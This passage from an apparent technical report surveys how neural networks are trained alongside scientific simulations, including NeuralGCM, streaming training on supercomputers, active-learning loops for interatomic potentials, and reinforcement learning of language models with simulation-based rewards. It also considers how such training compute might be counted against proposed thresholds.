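In a real code, a network calculates the correction from the current state. The backward pass also goes through the network and adds up the gradient for each weight over all the steps. The factor 0.9 becomes a large table of derivatives showing how each value in the solver's new state depends on each value in the old one. The program works backward through the solver's operations and computes only the products it needs, without writing out the whole table. Solver arithmetic is therefore part of both passes, and the gradient would be wrong without it.

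Jung and colleagues wrote this reverse code by hand, but a group that writes its solver in JAX, a Google programming library, gets it automatically.

### NeuralGCM

The best-known example is NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model from Google. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, combine a solver for the large-scale movement of air with a network for everything the solver leaves out, including clouds, radiation and rain. A preprint with the same title, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), gives the equation:

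∂X/∂t = Φ(X) + Ψ(X)

Here X is the state of the atmosphere, Φ(X) the rate of change from the solver's equations, and Ψ(X) the rate of change from the network. The network works on one column at a time and uses the same weights for every column.

The training data is ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. In each training example, a small network converts an ERA5 snapshot to the form the solver uses. The solver and the main network then run forward together, and another small network converts the results back. The loss compares the results with ERA5 at several points in the forecast and penalizes inaccurate values, blurred weather patterns and persistent bias. The gradient then passes back through the entire forecast.

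Early in training, the forecasts cover only 6 or 12 hours, because an untrained network soon makes longer ones unstable. Kochkov and colleagues gradually extend them to up to five days. For the model with a 1.4-degree grid (about 150 kilometres), the longest training forecasts cover three days, which takes 720 solver steps and 144 evaluations of the network.

In the 2023 preprint, a version with a coarser, 2.8-degree grid stayed stable for longer when it was trained on longer forecasts. With one-hour training forecasts, it became unstable within a few days. With training forecasts of up to 12 hours, its errors rose sharply after 13 days. With training forecasts of up to three days, 22 of 37 runs reached 40 simulated years, and the other 15 failed. These results fit the idea that training over many steps limits the growth of errors.

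With a 0.7-degree grid, NeuralGCM was about as accurate as GraphCast, a leading model made only of neural networks, for the first one to three days. A version that produces many possible forecasts had lower errors than the European weather centre's set of forecasts for almost all variables over 15 days. In a one-year climate simulation, NeuralGCM produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in ERA5. It could simulate 70,000 days of weather in 24 hours on one TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. A conventional model with a much finer grid simulated 19 days in the same time on 13,824 processor cores. NeuralGCM did poorly in climates unlike its training data. Its response was unrealistic when Kochkov and colleagues raised sea temperatures by 4 degrees.

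Most of the computing in NeuralGCM is solver work. One evaluation of the network takes about as much computing as 1.5 solver steps, but at 0.7 degrees the network runs only once every eight solver steps, so the solver does about 84 percent of the computing when the model runs forward. (At 1.4 degrees, with five solver steps per evaluation, its share is about 77 percent.) Training the 0.7-degree model took 256 TPUs three weeks. At each chip's top speed of about 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that is at most 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth of the lowest ban threshold among the draft agreements. If the backward pass divides between solver and network as the forward pass does, the network's part is at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Counting the solver as training would therefore make the total about six times larger.

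As in the cylinder run, the solver and the network are parts of one program on the same chips, so an outside observer could not get these two figures. Precision, which often separates solvers from networks, is not much help either, because the solver also uses the TPUs' low-precision units, which Google built for neural networks. The preprint describes how the solver uses large matrix multiplications on these units to convert fields between grid points and waves, which takes up much of its time. Someone with the source code could count the operations in each part, but would still have to decide which ones are training.

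### After NeuralGCM

Later work has made NeuralGCM more stable. In *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), all 37 simulations ran from 1980 to 2023 once the global average surface pressure was held fixed. The model's physics is still incomplete. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM does not take greenhouse gases or aerosols as inputs, so it reflects global warming mainly through the sea temperatures that users supply.

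*Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained partly on satellite measurements of rainfall. Older methods can't easily use these measurements because they train the network separately from the rest of the model. That requires data on how clouds changed each layer of air, whereas satellites measure how much rain fell. When the gradient passes through the whole model, the loss can include any quantity the model predicts. The model's error in average rainfall was 0.45 millimetres per day, compared with 0.74 for conventional climate models. All 37 simulations completed 20 years.

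Yuval and colleagues had to train about 50 to 100 models to find one this stable. They changed the method along the way, but still expect finding another to take tens of attempts. A compute figure for the published model alone would leave out nearly all of that training.

*NeuralOGCM* (2025), from another group, describes an ocean model that uses the same approach. Training adjusts both a correcting network and quantities in the physical equations. Some of the learned numbers in such a model belong to the solver, so even a parameter count can't cleanly separate the solver from the network.

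Researchers also use gradients without training anything, as with the backward passes that give forces in the chemistry model UMA-M. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) uses gradients through NeuralGCM, with the weights fixed, to find small changes in the starting weather that would make a heatwave more extreme. Like training, this takes far more memory than an ordinary forecast because the backward pass needs information from every step. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) uses gradients through NeuralGCM and two other models to improve plans for deliberately altering the climate.

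### Switching and retraining

Some codes adjust how heavily they rely on a network during the run. Sarauer and colleagues mention a method by Heuer and colleagues (2025) that mixes the network's answer with the conventional scheme's when the network is uncertain. Lin and colleagues tested a related training technique that gives the network extra outputs to predict the size of its own errors. Such a code may do the same amount of network arithmetic however much it relies on the network, because the network may have to run before the program can estimate its uncertainty.

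Foltin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Framework for tracking metadata, lineage and model provenance*, built a workflow that collects unfamiliar cases and retrains on them. It switches between networks, not between a network and physics. The task is to estimate the energy of small ocean eddies, which a coarse simulation can't represent, from a detailed simulation with a 5-kilometre grid. It works as follows:

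1. Foltin and colleagues sort a year of data from the detailed simulation into six groups of similar conditions. They leave out one group, with strong rotation, to create a known gap.
2. Two networks of different designs train on the rest.
3. The detailed simulation runs for another 30 simulated days and sends its data to a database held in memory. A separate program picks out the data that belongs to the missing group.
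4. Both networks train again with the new examples. The workflow repeats the simulation and the training until at least one network is accurate enough on the missing group.
5. The workflow loads the better network into the database, and a coarse simulation with a 20-kilometre grid calls it at every time step.

In the last stage, each processor running the coarse simulation sends its inputs to the database, which runs the network and returns the answer. The weights no longer change, so this stage is inference. In a snapshot of the results, the eddy energy from the network looked closer to the detailed simulation than the eddy energy from the conventional scheme, which was almost 50 percent too high at its peak. Foltin and colleagues designed this simple test to show that the workflow could keep track of its data and models, and they make no scientific claim for it.

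A code that switches to a conventional physics scheme when its network is uncertain could gather training examples in the same way. Each switch would produce an answer for a kind of case the network had not learned, and the code could save that answer. As with OMol25, the calculation could finish before anyone knew whether a network would be trained on the result.

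## Training a network while the simulation runs

A simulation can also pass training data to a network while it runs, through memory instead of files. Kelling, Bolea and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Scientist*, distinguish two forms. In-situ training keeps the data within one program's memory, as in the cylinder run on Aurora, where the network sits inside the solver. In-transit training moves the data from the simulation's memory to that of a separate training program. (Usage varies, and some researchers call both in-situ.)

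Unlike the chemistry calculations behind OMol25, these simulations do not leave a complete dataset. Most of the data exists only briefly, so the network has to train while the simulation runs.

### More data than the file system can take

Researchers train networks this way mainly because large simulations produce data faster than a supercomputer can store it. Kelling and colleagues use PIConGPU, a program that simulates plasmas. At each time step, it calculates the electric and magnetic forces on a vast number of particles, moves the particles, and updates the fields on a grid. On a quarter of Frontier, the complete particle data for one step would be about 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes). Frontier's file system can write about 10 terabytes per second, so saving one step would take about 100 seconds, while computing it takes between 0.1 and 1 second. A simulation has thousands of steps.

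Kelling and colleagues tested streaming as an alternative on up to 9,126 of Frontier's nodes. PIConGPU produced 5.86 gigabytes per node at each step, and a second program on the same nodes read the data, timed the transfer and discarded the data without training a network. The combined rate reached 20 to 30 terabytes per second, two to three times the file system's rate. A large run can produce particle data much faster, at 1,000 terabytes per second or more, so the simulation still has to slow down or send only a selection of its data.

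Avoiding files doesn't always save time, either. Tummalapalli, Park and colleagues (2025), in *In-Transit Data Transport Strategies for Coupled AI-Simulation Workflow Patterns*, measured transfers on Aurora with stand-in programs that imitate the timing of a solver and a trainer. When the solver and trainer shared each node, memory was much faster than the file system. On 512 nodes, a 32-megabyte transfer took about as long as one iteration of the programs through memory, and about ten times as long through the file system. But when many simulations on separate nodes fed a single trainer, the file system did best overall of the three methods tested. Tummalapalli and colleagues kept each method's default settings and did not test the kind of direct streaming that Kelling and colleagues used.

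### From a time step to a weight update

In the full workflow on Frontier, a training program takes the place of the one that threw the data away. It works as follows:

1. PIConGPU advances the plasma by one time step and calculates the radiation that the particles emit. It then publishes the step, which means that it holds the data in memory and sends the trainer a short description of what is there and where.
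2. The trainer runs many copies of the network, one per processor. Each copy's process reads the part of the data it needs, mostly from its own node. Once the trainer has closed the step, PIConGPU can delete the data.
3. The new samples go into a buffer in the trainer's memory, alongside samples from earlier steps.
4. Each copy draws a batch of new and old samples from its buffer and does a forward and a backward pass. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same parameter update, so they stay identical.
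5. The trainer can repeat this many times, with a fresh batch each time, before it takes the next time step. If it falls behind, the simulation can wait.
6. As more samples arrive, the buffer deletes old ones. No copy of them remains, which also makes it hard to repeat the training later as a check.

### Forgetting and replay

The buffer is needed because a running simulation delivers its time steps in sequence, whereas ordinary training shuffles a stored dataset so that every batch contains a mixture of cases. If the network trains only on the latest steps, each update fits the weights to them, and the loss does not penalize growing errors on earlier steps. The resulting drop in accuracy on earlier data is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy, experience replay, is to keep some old samples and mix them into new batches.

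*In Situ Training of Implicit Neural Compressors for Scientific Simulations* (Simpson, Becker and Doostan, 2025) measures how much difference replay makes. The network takes a position and a time as input and returns the simulated values at that point. It has far fewer parameters than the simulation has values, so it serves as a compressed copy. The researchers fed it three recorded simulations one snapshot at a time, with only the current snapshot available in full.

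To replay earlier snapshots without storing them, they kept a sketch of each one, a much shorter list of numbers that a random matrix S produces from the snapshot. With high probability, such a matrix roughly preserves the distance between any two snapshots p and q:

(1 − ε) ‖p − q‖² ≤ ‖Sp − Sq‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖p − q‖²

Here ε is a small number. If the sketch of the network's output is close to the stored sketch, the output itself is therefore probably close to the deleted snapshot. The loss at each update is

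loss = error on the current snapshot + 5 × average error on a batch of sketches

The sketches were 1 to 5 percent of the size of the snapshots. The table gives the error over the whole simulation at the end of training.

| Simulation | Training on stored data | One snapshot at a time, no replay | One snapshot at a time, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting gas jet | 2.2% | 84% | 2.6% |
| Diffusion in a neuron | 0.6% | 125% | 0.8% |
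| Turbulent flow in a channel | 5.4% | 77% | 5.2% |

A network that returned zero everywhere would have an error of 100 percent, so the network trained without replay retained almost nothing of the earlier snapshots. With replay, the results were close to those of ordinary training. But the largest of the three datasets was only 1.6 gigabytes, and the training used a single GPU.

Large networks can also lose accuracy on earlier data when they are trained on new data. Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in Time*, studied Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. They trained it further on stored simulations of flow past a cylinder. After 20 passes, its error grew as much as 35-fold on some of the earlier kinds of data, but only 7 percent on another. They then trained it on laboratory measurements of the same flow, and it got worse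 at the cylinder simulations. When simulations made up 1 percent of the training data at this stage, the network kept more than 65 percent of the accuracy it otherwise lost.

Kelling and colleagues use two buffers for each copy of the network. The first holds the 10 newest samples. A sample that drops out of it moves to a second buffer, which holds 20 and deletes one at random whenever it needs space. Each batch has four samples from each buffer. The "old" samples are mostly not very old, because each new arrival in a full second buffer has a 1 in 20 chance of displacing any given sample. The probability that a sample is still there after k more arrivals is

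(1 − 1/20)ᵏ

The chance that a sample is still in the buffer is 36 percent after 20 arrivals and 0.6 percent after 100. Such a buffer protects the network against forgetting recent data, but in a long simulation it soon loses nearly all the data from the beginning.

### Two systems from 2023

Balin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *In Situ Framework for Coupling Simulation and Machine Learning*, trained an autoencoder to compress the output of PHASTA, a fluid solver. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that reduces data to a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the data from the list. The idea was to train it early in a simulation and then save only the short lists, so that researchers could keep many more time steps.

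The flow solver PHASTA simulated turbulent flow over a flat plate, on a mesh of 36 million elements, using 40 nodes of the Polaris supercomputer at Argonne. On each node, the solver ran on 24 processor cores and the training ran on all four GPUs, for a total of 960 solver processes and 160 GPUs. A database in each node's memory passed data between the two. PHASTA sent its pressures and velocities to the database every second time step, and the trainer made about 20 passes over each snapshot.

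The solver spent less than 0.05 percent as much time on the coupling as on the flow equations. The trainer spent about 6 percent of its time fetching data and waiting for the first snapshot. The autoencoder made the data 1,700 times smaller, but with an error of 10 percent, and a version that compressed the data only 340 times was not meaningfully better. PHASTA used no GPUs, so, as with OMol25, monitoring only GPUs would have missed the simulation.

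In that case, the researchers wanted the simulation itself and used the network to store it. Meyer, Schouler and colleagues (2023), in *High Throughput Training of Deep Surrogates from Large Ensemble Runs*, instead ran simulations only to train a surrogate. Their software, Melissa, starts many runs of a solver with different inputs and streams every time step to one trainer. They tested it on the spread of heat across a square plate, using a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 points and 100 time steps per run. Each run used a random starting temperature and a random temperature for each of the four edges. The network had 514 million parameters and predicted the whole temperature field from these five numbers and the time.

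Meyer and colleagues compared three kinds of buffer. The simplest supplies samples in the order they arrive and uses each one once. The second also uses each sample once but picks at random. The third, which they call the Reservoir, holds up to 6,000 samples, starts picking at random once it has more than 1,000, and can reuse them. When the Reservoir is full, a new sample replaces one that the trainer has already used. If the trainer has not yet used any of them, the simulations pause. *MelissaDL x Breed* (2024) also describes this pause in a later version of the software.

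The table shows the results for 250 simulations and one GPU, with a single pass over stored data for comparison.

| Source of batches | Samples per second | Mean squared error on new simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer, in order of arrival | 118 | 391 |
| Buffer, random, each sample once | 114 | 135 |
| Reservoir | 148 | 80 |
| Files, one pass | 13 | 83 |

The order of the samples matters, since all four networks trained on the same simulations. Reusing samples also kept the GPU busy between one group of simulations and the next.

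In the largest test, Melissa ran 20,000 simulations, 512 at a time, on 5,120 processor cores. They produced 8 terabytes of data, which Melissa used to train a network on four GPUs as it arrived, without storing it. The whole run took just under two hours. Meyer and colleagues also trained the same network from files on 250 simulations, with 100 passes over the data, which took more than 24 hours on four GPUs. The streamed version processed samples about 13 times faster and had a 47 percent lower error.

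Much of the gain in accuracy probably came from having 80 times more simulations, which streaming made practical. At the computing centre's prices, the streamed run cost about €64 and the file-based one €49, while storing all 8 terabytes would have added more than €400. Streaming's speed advantage depends partly on how well the file-based version reads its data, and Meyer and colleagues say faster methods exist.

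By default, Melissa requests one job for the trainer and a separate job for each simulation, so a scheduler's log could list thousands of jobs for one training run. It can also run the simulations inside a larger allocation, as it did in these tests because the simulations were short.

### Half of each node for each task

PHASTA's solver and trainer used different kinds of chip, but in the Frontier workflow the simulation and the training both use GPUs. A Frontier node has four GPUs, each with two dies that work as separate processors. Kelling and colleagues ran PIConGPU on four of each node's eight dies and the training on the other four, so that data rarely had to leave the node.

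The simulation modeled two streams of plasma flowing past each other in opposite directions, which form vortices where they meet. Astronomers can observe the radiation from such a plasma but not the motion of its particles. The network was trained to infer the motion from the radiation, a problem with no unique answer because different motions can produce the same radiation. One part of the network compressed the positions and momenta of 30,000 particles to 544 numbers and rebuilt a smaller set of particles from them. Another part learned to convert between these numbers and the radiation.

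The predicted momenta agreed well with the simulation in the undisturbed streams. In the vortices, where particles from both streams mix, the network correctly predicted two groups of particles but often got their average momentum wrong. The predictions were still good enough to tell which region the radiation came from. Kelling and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle.

The training runs used only 8 to 96 nodes, at most about 1 percent of the number in the streaming test. Beyond about 100 nodes, the trainer ran into a limit on open network connections. Efficiency had already fallen to about 35 percent at 96 nodes, so a batch took nearly three times as long as on 8 nodes, although each die had the same amount of work. One cause was averaging gradients, which makes every copy of the network wait for all the others. The other was a part of the loss that compared samples across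 all the copies. The simulation scales much better because each part of the plasma exchanges data only with its neighbours.

Tummalapalli and colleagues also describe an even split on Aurora. NekRS, the fluid solver from the cylinder run, uses six of the twelve GPU sections on each node, and the other six train a network to forecast the flow. The solver provides a snapshot every 100 steps. After 5,000 training iterations, the trainer signals the solver to stop. In one production run, NekRS had taken 10,108 steps by then. The solver and trainer are separate programs that do not wait for each other, but the training determines how long the simulation runs.

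### The Recycler

The largest of these systems trains one network on hundreds of simulations at once. *The Recycler* (Rao, Berrill and colleagues, 2026) again used PIConGPU on Frontier, and its team overlaps with the one behind the earlier Frontier workflow. It simulated an accelerator in which a laser pulse passes through a gas and leaves a wake of electric fields that speeds up electrons over a few millimetres. The energy of the electron beam depends on the laser settings in complicated ways, so researchers need many simulations to find good settings.

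The network trains on small cubes of the simulated fields, 48 cells on a side. It divides each cube into 512 patches, receives a random tenth of them and learns to reconstruct the rest, so the training needs no labels. Rao and colleagues call such a network a frontier model, in the scientific sense of a large model for one discipline. Its encoder has only two transformer layers, while language models have dozens.

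Each simulation runs on four nodes and feeds one copy of the network, and eight copies fit on a training node. In the largest run, 256 simulations used 1,024 nodes and training used 32, so simulation took up 97 percent of the nodes.

Rao and colleagues had planned to run the simulations and the trainer as separate jobs, but two features of Frontier prevented this. Programs in different jobs cannot read each other's memory directly over the fast network, so the data would have had to take a slower route. The scheduler also could not guarantee that separate jobs would run at the same time. They therefore ran everything as steps of one job, which also let a new simulation start on the nodes of a finished one without waiting in the queue. On a machine without these limits, the same computation could have appeared in the records as several jobs.

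Each copy of the network has three buffers. The first holds the 4 newest samples from its simulation, the second holds 24 older ones, and the third holds 9 samples from files that earlier simulations left on disk. A batch contains 24 samples from the stream and 8 from disk. The three buffers take 42 gigabytes per copy, and the buffers and batches of eight copies nearly fill a node's memory. The streaming buffers keep samples only briefly, but the files allow a batch to include samples from simulations that ended days ago.

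These files contain only a thousandth of the data the simulations published. Each simulation runs for 110,000 time steps and publishes its fields at every tenth step. Each published step is 12.6 gigabytes, so saving them all would take 138 terabytes per simulation. PIConGPU saved 11 randomly chosen steps, or 138 gigabytes. The files from all 256 simulations still came to about 35 terabytes, and the project reached its storage quota even though Rao and colleagues had made the simulations 16 times smaller than usual.

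The network also received only part of the 138 terabytes. The trainer read only the central region of the fields, about 1.15 gigabytes per step, or at most around 13 terabytes per simulation. Each time it used a sample, it cut one small cube at random from that sample.

Rao and colleagues increased the number of simulations and network copies together from 8 to 256. Efficiency stayed close to ideal up to 16 and fell to about 31 percent at 256, so 32 times the hardware trained on only about 10 times as many samples per second. They attribute the drop mainly to averaging gradients, as in the earlier workflow. Most of the measurements come from single runs. Two runs with 128 simulations differed by 12 percent, and in the larger runs updates slowed over time, which Rao and colleagues could not explain.

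To test what the network had learned, Rao and colleagues froze the encoder and fitted a linear formula that predicts the average energy of the electron beam from the encoder's output. They fitted it on 77 simulations, using data from the first half of each. On other simulations, the predictions had an R² of about 0.59, and up to 0.76 when the researchers left out less informative parts of the simulated region. The predictions were about as accurate as a physicist's estimate from the electric field in all 11 saved snapshots, including the late ones.

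The network had evidently learned something about the physics, since the time of the snapshot alone predicted nothing. But the encoder had already trained on the simulations used in this test, though the linear formula had not been fitted to them, so the result does not show how well the encoder would do on new simulations. Rao and colleagues also do not compare the encoder with a network trained only on the saved snapshots, so it is unclear how much the streamed data improved the predictions.

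When a simulation ended, a supervising program started another with new values for the width, strength and focus of the laser. In this run, it drew the values at random from fixed ranges. The design also lets the network influence the choice, for example by directing new simulations to cases where its predictions are uncertain. Rao and colleagues plan to add this next.

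## Loops in which the model chooses the next simulation

The change that Rao and colleagues plan would turn the Recycler into an active learning system, in which the current model helps choose the next calculation and the result becomes training data. The method suits problems where each calculation is expensive and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. It works as a loop:

1. Train a model on the calculations done so far.
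2. Use the model to score candidates for the next calculation, either by how uncertain its predictions are or by how much the results are likely to help.
3. Run the expensive calculation on a few of the candidates with the best scores.
4. Add the results to the training data and train again.
5. Stop when the uncertainty stays below a set threshold in the simulations of interest, or when the budget runs out.

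*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) distinguishes two ways to schedule the steps. In an on-the-fly loop, a simulation runs on the model's predictions and pauses whenever their uncertainty passes a threshold. The program then does the compute-intensive calculation, updates the model and resumes the simulation. For simple elements and small molecules, such a loop sometimes needs fewer than 100 of these calculations. In a pool-based loop, the model scores a large collection of candidates at once, and the program sends a batch of them for calculation.

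The model need not be a neural network. VASP, a widely used program for quantum calculations, has an on-the-fly method based on Bayesian regression. In a teaching exercise, Balin and Lusch screen about 130,000 molecules with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a molecule's properties from the most similar stored examples. Training such a model mostly means storing the examples and uses no gradients.

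### Learned forces between atoms

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of atoms by repeatedly calculating the force on each atom and moving the atom slightly. DFT, the quantum method behind the OMol25 dataset, gives accurate forces but often takes 10 to 1,000 CPU-hours for one arrangement of atoms, according to *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026). A network trained on DFT results is much faster, but the forces it predicts can be badly wrong if the simulation reaches arrangements unlike the training data.

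Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, describe software that finds such arrangements and sends them for DFT calculation. They used it to build a network for copper. In each round, the software trains four networks on the same data, starting from different random parameters. It then measures how much their forces differ for a given arrangement:

ε = maxᵢ √⟨ ‖Fᵢ − ⟨Fᵢ⟩‖² ⟩

Here Fᵢ is one network's force on atom i, the angle brackets mean an average over the four networks, and the maximum is taken over all atoms. Suppose the networks give forces of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 electronvolts per ångström on one atom, all in the same direction. The average is 0.55 and the spread is 0.11. If no other atom has a larger spread, ε is 0.11.

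*Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the method, explains why the spread indicates error. Networks with different starting points end up with different parameters that all fit the training data, so their predictions agree near that data but usually diverge far from it. The method compares forces because the total energy of an arrangement can hide a large error at a single atom.

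The copper loop sorts arrangements by ε:

- Below 0.05, the networks are accurate enough and DFT would be a waste.
- From 0.05 up to 0.20, the arrangement is a candidate for DFT.
- At 0.20 or above, the software discards the arrangement, which is probably unphysical, for example because two atoms are almost on top of each other.

The exploration takes little compute because the networks supply the forces. For solid copper, the first round in each temperature range ran 600 simulations of 2 picoseconds each, and the last ran 2,400 of 6 picoseconds each. The software saved the atoms' positions every 0.02 picoseconds. The temperature rose over the rounds to twice copper's melting point, and pressures reached 50,000 times atmospheric pressure. When a round produced too many candidates, the software randomly selected up to 300 per crystal structure (100 for surfaces).

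After 48 rounds, the loop had explored 25 million arrangements and run DFT on 7,646 of them, or 0.03 percent. At 10 CPU-hours each, the low end of the usual range, those calculations would take about 76,000 CPU-hours, compared with 250 million for the whole set. The real saving is smaller, because arrangements 0.02 picoseconds apart are nearly identical and nobody would run DFT on them all. Chepkasov and colleagues put the typical saving at about a factor of ten for networks built for one material.

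Even that figure needs caution. Chepkasov and colleagues also report that in several recent comparisons, the spread between the networks' predictions was only weakly related to their true error. They also note that the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random sample. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) adds that the model is least reliable in the early rounds, when it has little data to guide its choices.

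The basic method has changed little since 2019. *Learning Between the Lines* (2026) also uses four networks, each trained on a different random split of the data, and trains a new set after every 200 new structures. The starting point has changed more. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, many groups now use active learning to fine-tune a large pretrained model instead of training a new one from scratch.

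### Where the computing goes

Most of the computing in these loops usually goes into the quantum calculations. In a study of a silicon surface in *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials* (2026), exploration and fine-tuning took about 60 GPU-hours and DFT took about 3,060, or 98 percent of the total. Both ran on the same type of GPU, so this comparison avoids the conversion between CPU and GPU time that made OMol25 hard to assess. DFT's share of the FLOP could still be quite different, because DFT programs mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, which this GPU does at about 1/32 of its 32-bit speed.

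Training is harder to delimit than it looks from the 98 percent figure. In the copper run, Zhang and colleagues trained each of the four networks for 400,000 parameter updates. If they did this in all 48 rounds, they made about 77 million updates, compared with 8 million for the final network. Around 90 percent of the updates would then have gone into networks used only to choose data. A count that covered only the final network would miss those updates.

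The parts of the loop can also run on different machines. Zhang and colleagues ran training and exploration on GPUs and DFT on 28-core CPU machines. Their software writes and submits the job scripts, and resubmits failed jobs up to three times. As with Melissa, a single loop can therefore appear in the records as many separate jobs. But the calculations are much more clearly linked to the model than with OMol25, because the software selected each arrangement to improve this particular network. A counting rule could treat such calculations differently from those done for a general-use dataset.

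These loops can use a large part of a supercomputer. *Automated discovery of a robust interatomic potential for aluminum* (2020) describes a loop designed to run on hundreds to thousands of nodes of Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The loop started with about 400 random, disordered arrangements of atoms and continued until the exploration simulations required too much computation.

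### Searching for molecules with Colmena

Sometimes the network is only a tool for finding something else. In *Colmena*, Ward, Sivaraman and colleagues (2021) searched 100,000 molecules for those with the highest ionization potential, the energy needed to remove an electron, as part of work on battery electrolytes. One simulation took about six node-hours on Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne, so simulating every molecule would have taken about 600,000 node-hours.

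A group of 16 networks, first trained on 2,563 existing results, scored the molecules instead. Scoring all 100,000 takes about 0.3 node-hours. The average of the 16 predictions estimates the molecule's ionization potential, and their spread estimates the uncertainty. A common score for this kind of search adds the two:

score = μ + κσ

where μ is the average, σ the spread, and κ a number that sets how much the search favours unfamiliar molecules. With κ at zero, the search only follows the current predictions, while a large κ makes it mostly collect information.

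Ward and colleagues limited each retraining task to 15 minutes on one node, so retraining all 16 networks would take at most 4 node-hours, less than simulating a single molecule. Yet the search found good molecules 100 times faster than an unguided one.

Colmena gives the same nodes different work over time. *Employing Artificial Intelligence to Steer Exascale Workflows with Colmena* (2024) describes how the molecule search began by scoring molecules on all nodes, switched to simulations, and later moved some nodes to retraining and scoring. Running these tasks side by side increased the number of high-performing molecules found by another 20 percent. A controlling program sends each task through a queue for its type and receives back a message that includes the task's running time. Colmena's messages therefore show which tasks were retraining and which were simulation, even when the scheduler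 records only one job.

### Generating new candidates

Colmena chose from a fixed list, while *MOFA* (Yan, Hudson and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system in which the network generates the candidates. The system searched for metal-organic frameworks that could capture carbon dioxide. These frameworks are porous crystals made of metal clusters joined by organic molecules called linkers. The researchers started with a generative network for drug design and fine-tuned it to propose linkers. Other programs assembled the crystals and tested them in increasingly compute-intensive simulations. The network trained again on the linkers that did well while the rest of the workflow continued.

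The main run used 450 nodes with 1,800 GPUs for three hours. Generating one linker took 0.37 seconds on one GPU, and a stability simulation took 205 seconds on half a GPU. The quantum calculation, which only a few crystals reached, took 25 minutes on two nodes and reserved about 33,000 times as much GPU time as generating a linker. One of the new crystals ranked in the top five for carbon dioxide uptake in a comparison set of 4,547 similar structures, and ten ranked in the top 10 percent.

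Retraining in such a loop can greatly improve the model's predictions. In *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front* (2025), retraining on new quantum simulations raised a property-prediction network's precision in identifying the best molecules from 7 to 86 percent.

### Simulations that score a language model

The networks described so far learn from simulation results as examples of correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a simulation can instead supply a reward, a number that measures how good the model's output was. *AI-coupled HPC Workflows* (Jha, Pascuzzi and Turilli, 2022) describes an early scientific use, in which a network learned to set the temperatures in polymer simulations. That network had a single narrow task, but researchers have more recently used simulations to train language models.

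Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained language models to write solvers. They used three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available programming model, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each first learned from 2,048 examples of working solver code. Then the reinforcement learning began:

1. The model receives a description of an equation, such as the Navier–Stokes equations, and writes eight different programs to solve it.
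2. The training system runs the programs on test cases that the model has not seen.
3. It compares each result with a trusted solution and calculates a reward.
4. It adjusts the weights so that programs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The reward is

R = V × exp(−e / 0.05) × exp(−r / 2)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns usable numbers, and 0 otherwise. The relative error is e, and r measures how much better or worse the result satisfies the equation than the trusted solution does. To get the size of the adjustment, the system subtracts the average reward of the eight programs from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards.

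For example, suppose four of the eight programs crash, two have an error of 10 percent, and two have an error of 1 percent, and r is zero for the four that run. The rewards are 0, 0.14 and 0.82 respectively, and the adjustments are −0.70, −0.30 and +1.71. Only the programs with 1 percent error become more likely. If the reward depended only on whether a program ran, the system would treat the 10 percent and 1 percent errors the same. In a test with the middle-sized model, adding the error to the reward raised the success rate from 58 to 71 percent.

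No gradient passes through the simulation here, unlike in NeuralGCM. The simulation returns only a number, so any existing solver can provide the reward.

The largest model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 6 to 89 percent on the eight types of equation used in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model that Anthropic released in 2025, reached 24 percent without special training. On ten other types, the middle-sized model's chance of at least one success in eight attempts was 57 percent, up from 28 percent after the first stage alone, but it still did poorly on several of them.

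The split of computing between training and simulation is almost the reverse of that in the silicon study. Training took one to two days on eight GPUs, while 16 CPU processes ran the programs and calculated the rewards. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each GPU, two days of training is at most 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of the lowest ban threshold among the draft agreements. If each CPU process used one core at 40 billion FLOP per second, the simulations took at most about a ten-thousandth of that training total. The test problems were tiny, with grids of at most 24 × 24 points for the Navier–Stokes equations, so larger simulations could take a greater share of the computing.

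Much of the GPU work was inference, because the model wrote about 200,000 programs during training. Training kept the original weights frozen and adjusted only small added tables. These figures exclude the original training of Qwen2.5-Coder, which Cai and colleagues did not have to repeat.

### Physics questions and general ability

In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) used simulation to train general-purpose language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their program builds random arrangements of pulleys, blocks, springs and other objects, simulates them in the MuJoCo physics engine, and writes questions about the results, such as the speed of a block after three seconds. The model receives a reward if its answer is within 5 percent of the simulated value.

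The program discards about 15 percent of the questions because simplifying the arrangement would not change the answer, so a model could be right for the wrong reason. The training system also skips questions on which all of the model's attempts earn about the same reward, because the model has nothing to learn from them. The model's current performance therefore determines which simulation results it trains on, as in active learning.

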